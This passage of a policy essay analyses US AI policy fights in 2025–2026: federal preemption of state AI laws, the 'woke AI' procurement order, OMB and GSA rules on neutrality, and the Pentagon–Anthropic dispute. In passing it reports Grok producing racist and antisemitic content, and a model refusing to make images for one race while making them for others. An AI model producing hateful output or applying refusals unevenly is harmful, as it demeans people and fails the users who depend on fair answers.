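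Givens's distinction between harmonising the patchwork of state laws and suspending them seems right. A federal anti-discrimination standard would give companies one set of rules, while the moratorium would have left them with very few. Her defence of the states is weaker when one state's law affects people elsewhere. If a vendor redesigns its product nationwide to satisfy California, people in Texas live with a policy they had no vote on. That is a good argument for Congress to write a standard, but it doesn't justify blocking state laws when Congress hasn't written one.

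### The December order and the 2026 debate

In *The Proposed AI Moratorium Will Harm People with Disabilities. Here's How*, an op-ed written before the vote, Ariana Aboulafia, who leads CDT's work on disability rights, and her colleague Travis Hall predicted that if the moratorium failed, its supporters would try other must-pass bills. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), published on Schneier on Security, reports that a House Republican leader suggested adding it to the annual defence bill that November, and that a draft order then leaked in which the administration planned to use executive power against state laws. Senator Markey's office listed preventing algorithmic discrimination among the state protections at risk and urged Democrats to oppose the defence bill if it contained the moratorium, which Congress ultimately left out.

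Trump signed an order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot preempt state law on his own authority, so he told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous and to make states with those laws ineligible for some broadband money. This funding condition was close to the bargain Null had objected to in June.

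Trump singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That could happen if a developer altered accurate scores to equalise them. But the retrained benefits tool caught as much fraud as before and wrongly accused fewer people in group B. A law that pushed developers to look for such a version would make the results fairer without making them false.

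The order also called for a legislative proposal, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The order and the framework both conflict with the positions Null, Jain and Givens took in 2025. A search turned up no CDT statement on either, though CDT may well have published some.

They also seem to have gone against public opinion. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. That support is hard to reconcile with blocking the states before Congress has acted, though it doesn't settle whether state or federal rules should prevail when they conflict.

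Technology companies kept lobbying for a single national standard. At a May 2026 event, Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute repeated the concern that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation and harm American competitiveness (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). In July, by contrast, the civil-rights coalition The Leadership Conference (2026) asked a House Democratic commission on AI to support mandatory bias testing, to write disparate-impact liability into law and to leave out any preemption. A president would find such a statute much harder to undo than the safeguards OMB rewrote in 2025.

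Congress had not settled the question when Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. Three days later, Givens discussed the results on a podcast, which Hendrix (2026) transcribed in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*. Asked what would endure, she began with the cost of living and a broader feeling that neither the economy nor the government was working for people. She connected this to AI, which she expected to transform the country while "lawmakers sit idly by" without providing meaningful guardrails, and said that "the American people want action."

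Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, was more cautious on the same podcast. He thought the lasting message was opposition to Trump. He also thought voters were clearly hostile to AI and data centres, but he doubted that this would translate easily into a governing agenda, because politicians of every kind could now describe very different policies as tough on big tech.

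## July 2025 to 2026: the order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. In it, he accepted that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how AI models work in the private market. But he argued that agencies have an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology, and he singled out DEI. David Sacks, the White House adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that "really DEI is the main one", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*.

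The best-known incident behind the order happened in 2024, when Google's Gemini image generator answered requests for pictures of Vikings, Nazis and America's Founding Fathers with images of Black, Asian and Native American people. Oremus (2025) reported in the Washington Post article *Trump is targeting 'woke AI.' Here's what that means* that Google apologised, reprogrammed the tool and said the pictures were an accidental result of trying to appeal to users around the world. Trump cited the case without naming Google. He also cited a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races, and a model whose answer was that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

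Some research supported his side too. Fabio Motoki, a lecturer at the University of East Anglia, and his co-authors found that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered political questionnaires in ways that closely matched the average Democrat. But Motoki told Oremus that OpenAI's tools leaned Republican on some topics, such as American military supremacy.

### What the order requires

Agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's answers, whose developers followed two Unbiased AI Principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires a model to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas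 such as DEI". Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Trump did not define DEI exactly, but wrote that in AI it includes:

- hiding facts about race or sex, or distorting them;
- "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs";
- the use of concepts like critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism;
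- discrimination on the basis of race or sex.

The instructions for carrying this out are milder. Trump told OMB to write guidance that allowed for technical limitations and left vendors free to take different approaches. A vendor can be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. OMB also had to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence and weapons but not routine work such as payroll.

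If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke these terms and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the system, which could be high.

### A vague standard that may be easy to meet

CDT called the demand for neutrality "an impossible, vague standard" that the administration could "weaponize for its own ideological ends". Jain told The New York Times much the same, predicting that providers would find the standard impossible to meet (Roose, *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here*).

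Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a right-leaning nonprofit, had worried that the order would be too prescriptive. After reading it, he told Oremus it "will be straightforward to comply with". Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law and AI, a nonpartisan think tank, disliked the "woke AI" label but thought the text "pretty reasonable", since it allowed for technical difficulty and let companies comply by disclosing their models' instructions.

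The two sides were partly talking about different things. Any company can hand over a system prompt, but it cannot know in advance whether an official will accept its model's answer about transgender healthcare as neutral. The vagueness does vendors little harm while agencies only collect documents, but it would matter a great deal if officials began judging answers. Arnold also warned that a turn to "ideological pressure" would be a big misstep. "Impossible" was therefore too strong a word for the paperwork, but CDT had good reason to worry about officials' discretion. R Street, which liked the Action Plan, also thought this order raised concerns about government overreach and could undo much of the plan's good.

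### Whether the order is neutral itself

Jain pointed out to Oremus that the order rules out certain left-leaning viewpoints but no right-leaning ones. He suspected that officials would call any information about transgender care "woke", and said "that's inherently a point of view."

He was right about the examples, since every concept on Trump's list and all three incidents are associated with the left. New York University's Meltzer Center, which studies diversity law, described the target similarly in the Advancing DEI Initiative's *AI Meets DEI* (2026). But the general rule forbids partisan judgements of any kind, so an agency could also use it against a model that promoted right-wing dogma.

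Trump's examples did not include an obvious one from that month, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company had instructed Grok to put "truth-seeking" above political correctness, and Grok produced racist and antisemitic conspiracy theories and at one point called itself "mecha-Hitler". xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had each recently won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. In an email to supporters, CDT accused the administration of hypocrisy for demanding neutrality while trying to police what models produce.

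### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Amy Winecoff and Chinmay Deshpande of CDT published a technical analysis in August 2025 called *Anti-Woke AI is a Technical Mirage*. CDT summed up its conclusion the following April in joint comments on a draft contract clause. There CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) wrote that neutrality in AI tools is "neither technically definable nor measurable". (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.)

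The claim about definition is strong. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, gave Oremus the example of a chatbot that takes a middle position on gun control. An average user in Texas might find the answer liberal, one in New York might find it too conservative, and in France or Malaysia it could seem radical. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* makes the broader point that moderate opinions are also political positions, not neutral ones. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, that true political neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable.

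But their full title also promises a way to approximate neutrality, and "not measurable" goes too far. A tester can ask a model for the best case for stricter gun laws, then for looser ones, and compare the answers. If the model writes a careful essay for one side and refuses the other, the tester has measured a bias. In November 2025 Anthropic released an automated method for measuring political bias, with results for its own chatbot, Claude. Fortune (2025) reported that the company wanted Claude to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis".

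Such a test cannot determine which questions deserve equal treatment of both sides. Gun policy does, but a model that gave equal weight to both sides on whether astronauts landed on the moon would fail the truth-seeking principle. Someone has to decide which questions to treat which way, and people disagree about how to classify questions on climate change or transgender care. CDT's objection is sound against a federal pass mark for neutrality, but much weaker against asking vendors to run tests and publish the results.

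### Buying a product and controlling a company's speech

The First Amendment generally stops the government from compelling or censoring private speech, but it doesn't oblige an agency to buy every product. An agency that wants a chatbot to answer tax questions can require it to discuss only tax. Jain conceded to Oremus that the administration has some latitude to set standards for its purchases if the restrictions on speech relate to how it will use the products.

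CDT objected to going beyond that, telling Axios that under Supreme Court rulings the government can't use its spending to control what contractors say outside the scope of the contract. In 2013, for example, the Court struck down a requirement that American groups taking federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Under the same distinction, the government could specify the chatbot its employees use but could not make the vendor change the one it offers everyone else.

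It is unclear whether the order affects AI products outside government. It governs only what agencies buy, and a developer could sell them a version with a separate system prompt and leave the public version unchanged. But agencies must choose models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests that training matters too, and a company may use one trained model for all its customers. EFF argued that features companies add to win contracts "often roll down to the user".

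Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Roose that the policy seemed like "an unconstitutional act of jawboning", meaning official pressure on companies to change their speech. She also thought that perhaps nobody would sue, because powerful companies had given in so easily. She seems to have been right so far, as no lawsuit against the order has been widely reported, though one may exist. Law360's *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal* covers a suit by 19 states and Washington, D.C., but against a different order, on contractors' own DEI activities. CDT's constitutional argument is plausible, but Jain himself said it depended on how officials implemented the order.

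### Could correcting a bias count as DEI?

The order does not directly cover the invented benefits tool, which scores applications for fraud and is not an LLM. But suppose an agency buys an LLM that summarises job applications and recommends whom to interview. The developer tests it on résumés that are identical except for the first name. The model recommends 30% of the applicants with men's names and 20% of those with women's names. The developer retrains it until both figures are 25%.

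Nothing in the order clearly forbids correcting the model. The résumés were identical, so the gap was a mistake, and removing it makes the model more accurate. Trump's description of DEI includes sex discrimination, which gives an agency a reason to object to the uncorrected model.

Other corrections are more exposed. EFF cites a finding that more than 90% of AI-generated pictures of judges showed men, although 34% of real judges are women. A developer who raised the share of women to a third would make the pictures more representative of real judges, but would also have deliberately altered "sexual representation in model outputs". With Gemini, history settled what the Founding Fathers looked like. Nothing settles what an imaginary judge looks like, so an official would have to decide whether the change was a correction or a manipulation. (The order binds agencies only on language models,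 but OMB later told them to use its guidance for image tools where practicable.)

The developer's wording could also matter. If its documents describe the résumé fix as a remedy for "unconscious bias", they contain a phrase from Trump's list. Disclosure might protect the developer, since the order allows judgements that users can readily see, but it might also draw an official's attention to the fix. A cautious company could reword the documents or skip the fix.

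EFF predicted that the order would force developers to roll back efforts to reduce bias. The Leadership Conference (2025) said that there is no such thing as woke AI, only AI that discriminates and AI that "actually works for real people". CDT's press statements and joint comments concentrated on vagueness, viewpoint and political pressure. The joint comments warned that vendors would have to remove safeguards, but their examples were mostly safety measures, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests. The order's text does not require developers to stop correcting racial or sex bias, but it gives them a reason to be nervous about doing so.

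### OMB's guidance

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, repeats both principles but leaves out "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) noted that "woke" appeared only in the order's title and that the rest read more like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts.

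Every vendor must supply an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guides for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers tend to have most of this already, which supports Chilson's prediction. An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, including:

- system prompts and the types of output that filters block;
- results of the vendor's bias tests, such as paired political prompts;
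- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one.

The last item could reveal a correction that a vendor made to satisfy Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, a law Trump attacked the same day in his order on state laws. But OMB treats testing for bias as good practice. It also notes that truth-seeking would probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, which fits Jain's view that restrictions should relate to the product's purpose.

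Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report violations. They also had to write contracts that allowed termination if a vendor refused to correct a violation. OMB exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the memo to them where practicable. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), in the legal site Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors do run the bias tests, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though at the latest before extending them. Her complaint is in tension with CDT's, because self-evaluation is a poor way to catch a biased model but gives officials fewer chances to impose their own idea of neutrality. CDT doesn't seem to have published a statement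 on the memo when it came out.

### The fight over the contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many agencies use, went much further in a draft clause it circulated in early 2026. GSA put DEI back into the neutrality requirement, demanded a licence to use each AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies.

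CDT and its three partners objected in April that no company could comply with the clause because it contradicted itself, demanding unbiased tools while naming disfavoured viewpoints. This overstates the conflict, since a model could in principle avoid promoting DEI or any other ideology. They objected more convincingly that GSA never explained what terms such as "objectivity" would mean in practice.

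GSA's revised draft dropped the "all lawful purposes" provision but kept the principles, and would have let the government use its own benchmarks to judge compliance. In August, CDT, EFF, EPIC and Upturn asked GSA to remove the principles (EPIC, 2026). By then contractors were making a similar case. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that an industry coalition had argued that companies which merely supply someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". These businesses wanted federal contracts, so their complaint is useful support for CDT's technical argument.

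GSA largely gave way. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported on 1 October that agencies could use the final clause immediately. The clause became mandatory on 19 October.

| Text | What it asks of models or vendors | Names DEI? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "ideological dogmas" | Yes |
| OMB's memo, December 2025 | The same | No |
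| GSA's first draft, early 2026 | The same, plus use for any lawful purpose | Yes |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and documents about the principles on request | No, GSA cut the list of principles |

GSA still reserved the right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that meant and worried it could be code for rejecting disfavoured content. Anex-Ries called the final terms "a significant improvement". He added that an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor", but that the shorter clause left less opportunity for "political weaponization" (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

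On 20 October the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told buyers that compliance with the order and OMB's memo was mandatory, and sent them templates for documenting and enforcing the principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that buyers can adapt the templates' language to the risk of each purchase, so vendors may face different versions of the requirement that GSA had just pared back.

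### Pressure on companies

CDT's larger fear was that the administration would use federal purchasing to make AI companies conform to its politics. There is little sign that the order changed how most chatbots answer political questions. Brookings tested several and found that, apart from Grok, they had not changed significantly in response to the shift in Washington. Gemini and Claude repeatedly refused to answer its political quizzes. Companies might have changed less visible things that a political quiz would not detect, such as how they test for racial bias.

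CDT found a clearer example of pressure in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the possible use of Claude in autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. In their April comments, CDT and its partners grouped this ban with the "woke AI" order as "a concerted effort to wield federal procurement dollars" for political ends. *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had encouraged the comparison by presenting the dispute as a fight against "woke AI".

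The legal connection is weak, because the dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, and CDT did not suggest that Claude had failed a neutrality test. The Nextgov commentary even credited Claude with significant progress towards the neutrality the administration wanted. But the dispute bore out CDT's broader warning about political leverage. In August 2026 a federal judge called the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). A week later, a Pentagon official said the department still designated the company a supply-chain risk, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported.
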